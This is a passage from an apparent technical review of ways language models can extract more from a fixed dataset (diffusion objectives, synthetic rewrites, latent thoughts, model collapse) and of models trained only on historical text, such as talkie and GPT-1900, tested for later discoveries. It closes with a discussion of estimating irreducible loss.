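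These exercises add no facts, and many are almost the same. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that not every masking makes a significant difference. But the variety makes memorisation harder, as it does in masked-input regularisation.

Diffusion training also takes more computation. On average, the program blanks half the tokens, so each pass gives the model half as many predictions to learn from as next-token training does. The model has to learn to predict tokens in every order instead of just one. Earlier studies, in which models saw each token once, found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much computation as next-token models to reach the same loss.

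### When diffusion overtakes next-token prediction

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes. After a single pass over 100 million tokens, the next-token model had a loss of 7.07. The diffusion model's loss was 10.65, hardly better than guessing at random from its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With more passes, the diffusion model did better. The best next-token model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500, with no sign of overfitting.

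They then fitted the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues to both kinds of model. The constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value was about 500 for diffusion and about 31 for next-token prediction. For diffusion models, repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to 100 passes. These results compare repeated text with new text within each kind of model, so they don't show that a diffusion model learns more from each pass than a next-token model does.

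The computation diffusion models need to catch up with autoregressive models grows as U^2.174, where U is the number of unique tokens. The fitted curve gives about 5 × 10^19 arithmetic operations for 100 million tokens, and about 150 times as many for ten times as much text. For the 1.4 trillion tokens that Chinchilla was trained on, it gives roughly 80,000 times the computation DeepMind used. That last figure is extrapolated far beyond the tested range, but it suggests that diffusion is much more practical for small datasets than for the whole web.

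Ni and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total and varied how many of those tokens were unique. With 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion models overtook next-token models on benchmarks before training ended. With larger datasets, they had not yet done so when training ended. Higher-quality text also delayed the crossover. Larger models reached it earlier because larger next-token models overfitted sooner. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion.

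In another run, a diffusion model made 480 passes over a billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation. A next-token model scored 41%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on which guessing gives 25%, the diffusion model scored 33% and the next-token model scored 29%. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training computation as next-token models to reach their best performance. They also found that diffusion models eventually overfit if the dataset is small enough and the model large enough.

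### How much of the advantage is regularisation?

Both studies compared the two objectives at a weight decay of 0.1, which is far too low for next-token training on repeated data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens. At a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the next-token model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two are about level. The test may also have slightly favoured the next-token model, because its learning rate and number of passes were tuned together with weight decay, while the diffusion model kept its earlier settings.

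*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also concludes that the diffusion objective is not the main cause of the data efficiency. It attributes most of the gain to randomly masking tokens, and finds that next-token models with dropout and weight decay do as well or better. Prabhudesai and colleagues had instead attributed the gain to varying the prediction order. In their experiments, masking input tokens did not improve next-token models, but training on the same text in 16 orders brought the loss close to that of diffusion models. The two explanations are compatible if the benefit comes from making exact repetition rarer, since both methods do that.

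Masking uses no outside model, so its gain comes entirely from computation on the fixed text. Strong weight decay provides most of the same gain. The best evidence that masking adds a further benefit is that masked inputs still help a next-token model already trained with strong weight decay.

### Building new documents from a small collection

Another way to vary the training is to have a language model write new text based on the original data. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, start from the observation that language models need to see a fact expressed in hundreds or thousands of different ways before they learn it. A model trained on "A is B" may also fail to learn that B is A. A small collection of specialist documents might state each fact only once, so training on it directly works poorly.

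The EntiGraph method first has a language model list the important people, places and concepts in a document. It then gives the model the document again with two or three of these entities and asks how they are related in it. Each answer becomes a new training document. A text with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short text can produce thousands of documents, each about a different combination.

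Yang and colleagues applied this to 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to generate 455 million tokens from these texts, about 350 times as many. They then continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3 8B on the generated text and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals, without access to them. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generated tokens. Training on all the generated text gave the model 80% of the improvement it would get from having the source texts available when answering. When the model was trained on plain paraphrases instead, accuracy soon stopped improving much.

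The answers to these questions are in the source texts, so the method makes their content easier to learn. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the new documents, and it had learned to read, summarise and draw connections by training on far more text. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a learner could get from the 1.3 million tokens alone, or even from those tokens and Llama 3's training text.

### A generator trained on the same text

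Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, generated new text without an outside model. Ordinary pretraining treats each document as an independent sample, although many are related, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. Their method represents each document in the training collection as a list of numbers and compares the lists to find pairs of similar documents. A model already pretrained on the collection then learns to write the second document of a pair when given the first. It writes new companions for documents throughout the collection, and a new model trains on the original and generated text together.

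The generator has to work out what the two documents have in common. If c is the shared concept, the probability of the second document given the first is

P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) · P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over possible concepts. This assumes that, once c is known, the first document says nothing more about the second. In one example, a forum post reviewing coffee houses in San Diego led to an essay on espresso machines and beans. Yang and colleagues gave the generator no instructions about what to change.

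In one test of the method, each model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline trained on 10 billion unique tokens repeated 20 times. With the new method, 75 billion of the training tokens were generated text and the rest were repeats of the same 10 billion. This raised average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks by 2.32 percentage points over the baseline. A model trained on 200 billion unique tokens gained 5.54 points, so the method achieved 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much text.

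With 50 billion unique tokens and a training budget of a trillion tokens, the gain was 0.84 points, or 48% of the 1.73 points gained by a model with 482 billion unique tokens. But the improvement in predicting ordinary web text, converted to loss, was only about 0.004 nats, compared with 0.027 for the model with more unique text. In the smaller experiment, the corresponding improvements were about 0.10 and 0.20 nats. All runs used the same training settings, so part of the benefit might disappear if the baseline were tuned for repeated data.

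Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that rewriting a fixed dataset can help without a stronger teacher. The training budget doesn't include the generator's computation, but that matters little for a question about unlimited computation. If the network that compares documents was trained on other text, it could bring in some outside knowledge, though only about which documents are related.

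### Writing out the missing reasoning

Authors leave out much of the thinking behind a text. A textbook may state a result without the intermediate steps, so a model has to learn to predict the result directly. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had a language model write out the missing background and reasoning. They split each document into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, they gave the language model the preceding text and the passage itself, and it wrote a "latent thought" that could lead from one to the other. They trained a new model both to write a thought for a given passage and to predict the passage with the thought's help.

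In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then trained on the text and thoughts for 8 billion tokens. It scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The same model scored 5.7% after training on repeats of the original text, 11.2% after 8 billion tokens of new mathematical text, and 19.4% after training on paraphrases with added reasoning. Since the thoughts helped more than new human text did, much of the gain probably came from reasoning skills that GPT-4o mini had learned elsewhere.

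The second experiment comes closer to a fixed dataset. GPT-4o mini supplied thoughts only for a separate set of 240 million tokens, from which TinyLlama learned to write its own. The model then wrote four candidate thoughts Z for each passage X in a fixed collection of 1.92 billion tokens. The program gave each candidate the weight

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

where p(Z, X) is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the passage, and q(Z | X) is the probability with which it writes that thought after seeing the passage. It then picked one candidate at random in proportion to the weights. If two thoughts are equally likely on their own and equally likely after reading the passage, but one makes the passage five times as probable as the other does, the program picks it five times as often. A fresh copy of TinyLlama trained on the passages with the chosen thoughts and then wrote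 better thoughts for the next round.

Performance on MATH improved for three rounds, or four when Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned the models before testing them. A bound on the loss for held-out text also improved. GPT-4o mini provided the initial skill, and TinyLlama had been pretrained on other text. But the models improved from one round to the next using the same passages and no new outside help, so that improvement came from computation.

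### Thirty-two versions of the same document

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (March 2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested generated text with the strong regularisation they had used in their work on unlimited computation. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of web text, adding rewrites of each document by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The best model trained on the original text alone had a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 encyclopedia-style rewrites of each document lowered it to 3.41, equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much original text. Further rewrites seemed unlikely to help much.

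Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the multiple to 1.64 and worked better than putting the original first. Kim and colleagues suspect that a model learns more from reconstructing a detailed original from simpler rewrites, much as Finzi and colleagues found that predicting data in a harder order could teach a model more. Inserting 32 latent thoughts into each document instead gave a multiple of 1.80. With either kind of megadoc, the models could train for about five times as many steps without overfitting.

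Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as the students' original text, so the generator could have supplied much knowledge. Kim and colleagues give reasons to think that this knowledge isn't the whole explanation. A student five times larger gained more from the generated text, although one might expect a stronger student to have less to learn from the same teacher. But the larger student had also seen only 200 million tokens of human text, so the generator could still have taught it a lot.

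Kim and colleagues also found that the benefit adds to that of an ensemble. Models trained on text generated by the same kind of model had an ensemble floor of 3.32, almost the same as the 3.31 for ordinary models, while rewrites and megadocs lowered the floor by at least 0.12. They conclude that these methods provide something different from ensembling. But the generator could produce the same result by contributing knowledge that isn't in the 200 million tokens, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

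In the group's 2025 distillation experiments, a student of the same size reached 3.36 with text from an ensemble trained only on the 200 million tokens. Plain rewrites by a far more knowledgeable model did worse, at 3.41, and the best megadocs reached only about 3.34. Gains of this size therefore don't require outside knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that rewriting would work as well with a generator trained on such a small dataset, because models at that scale can't reliably follow instructions.

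### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

Reinforcement learning can train a model to produce useful thoughts by rewarding it for the result. This usually requires a way to check the result, such as a list of correct answers to mathematics problems. In ordinary text, the next token can serve that purpose. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has a model reason at length before it predicts the next token. The model gets a reward only if its prediction matches the actual token.

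*RLP* (2025) uses a graded reward instead:

reward = log p(next token | context, thought) − log p(next token | context)

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't use the thought. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If a thought lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The reward can be computed at every position in ordinary text, and it can be positive when a thought makes the right token more likely without changing which token is most likely.

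Both methods get their reward from the fixed text, with no outside checker. But sampling can only reinforce reasoning that the model already sometimes produces, so a test of whether a model can keep improving on a fixed dataset would also have to start from a model trained only on that text. Repetition limits the graded reward, because once a model has memorised a passage, it gives the next token a probability close to 1 without generating a thought first, and the reward can't rise much above zero. The model would therefore have to learn to reason from each passage before memorising it, or training would have to use a comparison model that hadn't memorised the passage.

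### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when each new model is trained on the previous model's output. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned a new copy of the original model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. The models got worse at predicting real text, and their output became increasingly strange. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

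One cause is that rare information disappears. If a fact appears in one document out of a thousand, a sample of a thousand generated documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample can't recover it. Errors in each model also become training data for the next. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less deterioration when they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation.

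Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each generation with adding the new data to it. They trained small transformers on simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the previous dataset, the test loss rose from one generation to the next. When the researchers kept the real stories and all earlier generated ones, it did not. In a linear regression model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations n. Keeping everything multiplies the first model's error by

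1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Avoiding collapse is a much weaker result than improvement. In that regression setting, later models never have lower error than the first, which trained only on real data. Linear regression finds the best fit to its data in one calculation, so more computation cannot improve the fit. When language models are trained by gradient descent, however, they leave some regularities in the data unlearned. Generated text can help a new model learn these, as in the distillation experiments, without contradicting the data processing inequality.

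Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, latent thoughts and megadocs all keep the original text in the training data. EntiGraph trains the model on generated documents instead, but its generator is given the original text for each one. In Kim and colleagues' best mixtures, up to about 90% of the training text came from the stream of generated and original documents, and loss kept falling as they added rewrites. However, an outside model wrote those rewrites, and there was only one generation of them. Ruan and colleagues' rounds of latent thoughts are closer to a recursive test, but each round started from the same base model and attached new thoughts to the same human passages, which limits how far errors can build up.

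The bootstrapped generator of Yang and colleagues shows why such limits are needed. After training on 10 billion unique tokens, it made factual errors in 15.1% of the documents it wrote, compared with 1.8% of real documents. With 50 billion tokens, the figure was 8.7%. A second generator trained only on these documents would have no way to distinguish the errors from the facts.

### What AlphaZero had that a text collection lacks

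AlphaZero learned without any human games and kept improving over millions of games against itself. At each position, its search program explored possible continuations, guided by the current network, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice of moves and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. AlphaZero could generate new positions for as long as the computers ran, and the rules of the game determined the result of every finished game.

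Sampling several latent thoughts and keeping the most useful one resembles this search, with the observed passage taking the place of the game's rules. But the passage can only be used to test whether a thought helps predict it. A thought that passes this test can still be false, just as Kepler's ellipses predict an orbit without the right account of force. Sampling more thoughts also adds no observed tokens to test them against, whereas AlphaZero gets new tests from each new game.

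Mathematics and programming are more like chess. A proof checker can test an unlimited number of new proofs, and running a program can show whether it gives the required output. The checker is an outside source of feedback, although its rules may take only a few kilobytes to state and may already appear in the training text. A model that learned to apply those rules exactly could, in principle, build its own checker and keep generating reliable exercises from a fixed dataset. No amount of computation could verify a new claim about what a nineteenth-century shopkeeper sold on a particular day, unless surviving records settle it.

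## Models trained only on old text

Researchers can't use a fixed text to test a new claim that a model derives from it, but they can sometimes use later history. They train a model only on writing from before a cutoff date, then test it for ideas that people first had after that date. If the model reaches one of these ideas, the old text contained enough to support an explanation that none of its writers had stated. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, posed the best-known question of this kind when he asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

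The cutoff date determines how much of the groundwork for general relativity the training text contains. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, which holds that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had measured the drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained. A model with this cutoff would have to combine these results and find the equations that connect them. A model with a 1904 cutoff would also have to come up with special relativity and the equivalence principle.

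### Programming lessons for a model from 1930

The most informative tests so far come from talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say they trained it on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They hoped to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 by the summer, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still ranked talkie among the largest models of its kind.

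General relativity was 15 years old by 1930, so talkie has to be tested in other ways. One test was whether a model trained on text from before digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. The team used HumanEval, a set of short problems that are each solved by writing a Python function. They gave the model some randomly chosen functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem. Allowing 100 attempts is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once.

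Models with the same architecture trained on web text scored far higher, though the old-text models' scores rose slowly with scale. The old-text models' correct programs were all simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that copied the function with small random changes might also produce the minus sign within 100 attempts.

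The web models had seen Python in training, so the gap doesn't reflect reasoning ability alone. The examples in the prompt also supply the rules of the language, so the test measures how well skills learned from old text transfer to new data, not whether a model can find an unstated explanation in the old text.

The team also compared talkie with a model that had the same architecture and training computation but learned from modern web text. talkie did worse on average, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Scanning errors probably explain part of the remaining gap. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from old texts transcribed by conventional software as from human transcriptions of the same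 texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. talkie could therefore have failed to learn things that were clear on the printed page.

### Surprise at later events

To study how well talkie anticipates the future, the team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising the model found them:

surprise = total loss on the description in nats / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

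Surprise here is the ordinary loss converted to bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models that split text into different tokens. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. TypewriterLM and other models trained on old text gave lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while the probabilities from the modern Llama 3.1 8B changed comparatively little across the period. The drop is therefore unlikely to come only from later descriptions being harder to predict.

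But the measure locates the cutoff only roughly. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a model of classical Chinese, reports that surprise began to rise before the nominal cutoff of 1840. The court chronicles that dominate the relevant part of the model's training text stop in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's records until 1856. Models with other cutoffs also showed a rise.

A model may assign high probability to a report of a later event without being able to predict the event itself. A report of a treaty, for example, may be easy to predict because newspapers describe treaties in much the same words. A better test would pair each real event with an equally plausible one that never happened, and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real one.

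### When later facts leak in

talkie also knows things that it shouldn't. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It also knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later material can enter an archive through a wrong date in a catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book. Luo and colleagues mention a model of London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

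Even a small leak of later text matters, because a new theory can be short. If one token in a million came from later writing, talkie's training text would contain 260,000 such tokens, enough for a physics textbook. A correct answer about later physics would then be little evidence that the model had worked it out itself, unless researchers could rule out a leak.

The training that turned talkie into a conversation partner could also have introduced modern knowledge, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM by accepting only training answers whose words all appeared in a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

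### GPT-1900 and the puzzles of early modern physics

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is a smaller model aimed at scientific discovery. It has 3.29 billion parameters, and its first stage of training used 22 billion tokens described as pre-1900 text. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and example conversations, and finally with reinforcement learning.

According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, each question presents evidence that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the radiation from hot bodies or radioactive decay. The model has to reason about why its physics fails and earns rewards for physics reasoning. It reached its best score on the project's physics evaluation, 0.58, after 385 steps. The card includes no explanation of the scale and no score from before reinforcement learning, so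 0.58 is no evidence that the model found a new explanation. Choosing the step with the highest score also tends to make a model look better than it would on fresh questions.

The dates of the training texts are a more serious problem. The physics reasoning models build on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, whose card lists pre-1905 physics texts among its training data. By then, Max Planck had explained the radiation from hot bodies using packets of energy, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity as one element turning into another. The training text may have contained the answers to two of the three puzzles. According to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard first-stage model was also trained on some data from after 1900. Hla built the Pre-1900 Only version from data with a stricter date limit to avoid this problem.

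Rewards can also pass on later knowledge. Suppose a judge who knows modern physics marks each answer right or wrong. Each mark carries at most one bit, but it takes perhaps only 100 bits to state that light comes in packets with energy proportional to frequency. A few thousand marks could therefore steer a model towards that statement, even if the old text gave no reason to prefer it.

Hla also trained *GPT-1905*, which has the same number of parameters, on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. The training text includes Planck's early work but nothing on special relativity, so the model would be a reasonable starting point for a test on Einstein's 1905 papers. Its model card lists a validation loss of 0.787 bits per byte and no physics results.

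These models may be too weak for such questions. On the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, Luo and colleagues found that the first-stage GPT-1900 got 23.9% right, about what guessing would give. The score was 35.6% for talkie and 51.6% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters. If a model can't answer school science questions, its failure to invent quantum theory is no evidence about what the old text contains.

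### Can compression account for general relativity?

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the obstacle isn't size. He disputes the view that scientific discovery consists of finding shorter descriptions of observations.

His argument is that Einstein had very little left to explain. Experiments had shown that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. Newton's laws fitted almost everything, and astronomers had attributed Mercury's drift to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A learner trained to reduce prediction error would have had almost no error left to reduce, and so no gradient pointing towards a new theory. The measurements of bent starlight that confirmed general relativity came years after Einstein had finished it. Deduction couldn't have supplied the theory's axioms either, because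 deduction starts from axioms.

Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a hypothesis to explain a surprising fact. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects released in the box would seem to fall just as they do on Earth, and from this he inferred that gravity and acceleration were the same thing. Zahavy thinks this step depended on the bodily experience of falling, which language models lack. He proposes that models would need a simulated physical world they could intervene in.

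An experiment by Vafa and colleagues supports the claim about gradients, since their orbit model predicted planetary motion almost perfectly without finding Newton's force law. But compression also shortens the theory itself, so a learner can gain by unifying two theories that both predict well. In 1911, physicists had special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light, and Newtonian gravity, which acts instantly. A single description of all known physics would have needed extra rules to include both.

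Zahavy anticipates this reply and answers that the simplicity of general relativity became visible only after years of complicated and incorrect equations, and that a compressing machine might instead patch Newton's theory by adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. For planetary data alone he is probably right. Describing an extra planet takes a mass and a few orbital numbers, perhaps 100 bits, and stating the geometry behind general relativity probably takes more. But the patch was getting worse, because astronomers had looked for Vulcan during eclipses and failed to find it. Nobody has calculated which theory would have given the shorter description of all the physical data recorded by 1911.

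The complicated route is a problem for methods like gradient descent, which have to improve step by step. An ideal learner that tries every short program doesn't have to pass through Einstein's failed drafts. This part of Zahavy's argument is therefore about how to search for a theory, and doesn't settle whether compression is the right standard for choosing one.

Zahavy's own example of abduction also provides a counterexample. He says that ARC-AGI puzzles require an abductive leap because two to five pairs of grids are too few for statistical induction. Yet Liao and Gu's CompressARC solved some of them by compression, with help from its architecture. He would still object that the puzzles lack the physical experience behind Einstein's idea.

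But the imagined box gave Einstein no new observations. He was reasoning from what he had already read and experienced, so the thought experiment is a case of getting more from old data. It is an open question whether writing records enough of that experience, though old books do contain many descriptions of falling. This may hardly matter for the 1911 test, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore read about the leap that Zahavy considers impossible for it, and he grants that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. An earlier cutoff would test his claim better.

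### Playing better than every player in the data

A model can outperform all its human sources without any new theory. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on records of online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. The model played at a rating of about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% of the available game points.

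The improvement came from changing how the model picks a move. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position and the rest split evenly between two mistakes. A model that imitates these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. If the program raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales, the model plays it 90% of the time. This works because the players make different mistakes, so the best move is still the most common choice even though most of them miss it. A similar model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't outplay them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data had too little variety.

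Voting works only when the right answer is already popular. If 99 texts out of 100 explain orbits by Newton's force and one suggests curved space, voting will almost always select Newton's force. An explanation that nobody has written down gets no votes. Averaging might still help with the calculations. According to Zahavy, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations in 1913 but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, and this delayed the theory by two years. A model that averaged out individual slips might avoid such an error, but it would first need the idea that gravity is curvature.

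### Hindsight and scale

People who test a model trained only on old text already know the discovery they want it to make, so they know which observations to mention in the prompt. Pavel Panchekha argues that scientists of the time couldn't have written a prompt that would lead a model to discoveries such as calculus, evolution or special relativity. Picking the right three puzzles from 1,000 open ones conveys only about 27 bits, but it saves the model from searching through 166 million combinations. A fairer test would include hundreds of the period's other unexplained results, most of which led nowhere.

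Failures are also hard to interpret, because these models were trained with little compute. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, talkie's training took about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. The models with cutoffs closest to Hassabis's date are smaller still. TypewriterLM's training text stops at 1913, as does that of the earliest Ranke-4B model. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters and, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), were trained on 80 billion tokens.

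None of these projects has tested what a model could learn from the same archive with far more computation. TypewriterLM was trained for only 2.6 passes over its 54 billion tokens, whereas dozens of passes and large ensembles improved predictions on small sets of web text. Levine and colleagues also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT. If talkie or GPT-1900 fails at a task, such a model might still be able to do it.

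Today's largest models are far more capable, but their training text contains the discoveries in question. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Dong Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by placing them in an unfamiliar physics framework, where they have to infer the rules, formulate them, make predictions and review the result. This makes it easier to tell reasoning from recall. But a person has to design the framework, so the test can't show whether the real historical record implies a theory that nobody had written down.

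## How one could tell that nothing is left to learn

When a model trained on old text fails to reach a later discovery, the text may lack the evidence or the training may have missed it. A developer faces the same ambiguity whenever validation loss stops falling. More computation or a different method might help, or there might be nothing left to learn from the text. Researchers have proposed several measurements that could help distinguish these cases.

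### The constant E in a scaling law

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, E is the loss that remains when both the model and the dataset grow without limit. If E were known, subtracting it from a model's loss would show how much of the source's structure the model still lacks. They estimated E at 1.69 nats per token.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Fitting the same formula to these runs gave an E of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the original authors explained that the original estimate differed because the fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop too early.

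The corrected fit lowers the estimate of how much Chinchilla had left to learn by about a third. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, the original constants predict a loss 0.23 nats above E, and the corrected ones predict 0.16.

E is hard to estimate because it has to be extrapolated from the measured losses. Suppose a very large model has losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.40 after training on 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens. The second drop is half the first. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase in data would halve the drop again, so the later drops would add up to 0.20 and E would be 2.20. The same calculation would give 2.27 if the last loss had been measured as 2.42, and 2.11 if it had been measured as 2.38. An error of 0.02 nats in one run therefore moves the estimate of E by up to 0.09.

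Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined this problem in four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those found by the standard procedure, then extrapolated to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by factors of 14 to 146. A better program for fitting the constants removes only part of the ambiguity. On synthetic data, predictions from two fits within 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that, in Hoffmann's own runs, formulas fitted to small models predicted large ones poorly, and the error grew with the gap in computation.

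The formula also assumes that the loss has a limit above zero. Mlodozeniec and Frei list several alternatives, including an earlier law by Kaplan and colleagues that has no constant term, so its predicted loss tends to zero. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists more, and treats Hoffmann's formula as an assumption. Over the range tested so far, a curve that levels off can look the same as one that keeps falling very slowly.

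Even a perfect fit would apply to only one kind of text and one tokeniser. The same text has a 25% higher E with a tokeniser that averages five characters per token than with one that averages four. The recipes of Kim and colleagues level off at 1.89 to 1.96 nats with unlimited data, but they used a different collection of web text, so the difference from 1.82 doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

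### The entropy of English

Measuring uncertainty per character avoids dependence on tokens. The entropy rate of English is the average uncertainty about the next character for a predictor that knows the language's statistics perfectly. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and used the number of guesses they needed to estimate this rate at about one bit per character. Later experimenters asked people to bet on the next letter, which gives tighter bounds.

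A language model plays the same game by giving a probability for every possibility, and its average loss is an upper bound on the entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's figure. A few months later, *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reported 0.77 bits per character for books from Project Gutenberg. Instead of using a language model, it grouped stretches of text that tend to be followed by the same letters. It also removed all punctuation, digits and capitals, which makes the text easier to predict, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a tighter estimate.

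Shannon thought that a reader's uncertainty about the next character levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four models of one to eight billion parameters. On web text and Wikipedia, the loss per character was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, while on poetry it seemed to level off at a higher value. Wolfgang Hilberg had argued from Shannon's data that the uncertainty after N characters falls in proportion to 1/√N, and so eventually reaches zero. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline, but because they saw no plateau in web text, the entropy of English may not be a single positive number that a model could reach.

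Two of their observations might suggest that the models are close to the limit, but neither shows it. Three of the four models had almost identical losses at long contexts, but all four are transformers trained largely on text from the internet, so they may miss the same things. For three of the models, the uncertainty in their own predictions also nearly matched their actual loss, as it would for a perfect predictor. But the two would also match for a model that ignored the context and gave every character its overall frequency in the language.

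Counting can show that a model has more to learn. Scheibner and colleagues counted pairs of characters in web text, without using a model, and found weak correlations between characters thousands of places apart. A model with a context of only a few hundred characters can't use these correlations. But finding no correlations would have ruled out only one simple kind of regularity.

### A floor belongs to a method

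A recipe floor is more relevant to the developer's problem because it concerns one fixed dataset. Kim and colleagues estimated floors of 3.43, 3.34 and 3.27 for successive methods trained on the same 200 million tokens. Each method had a lower floor than the one before, so each floor was a limit of the method rather than of the data.

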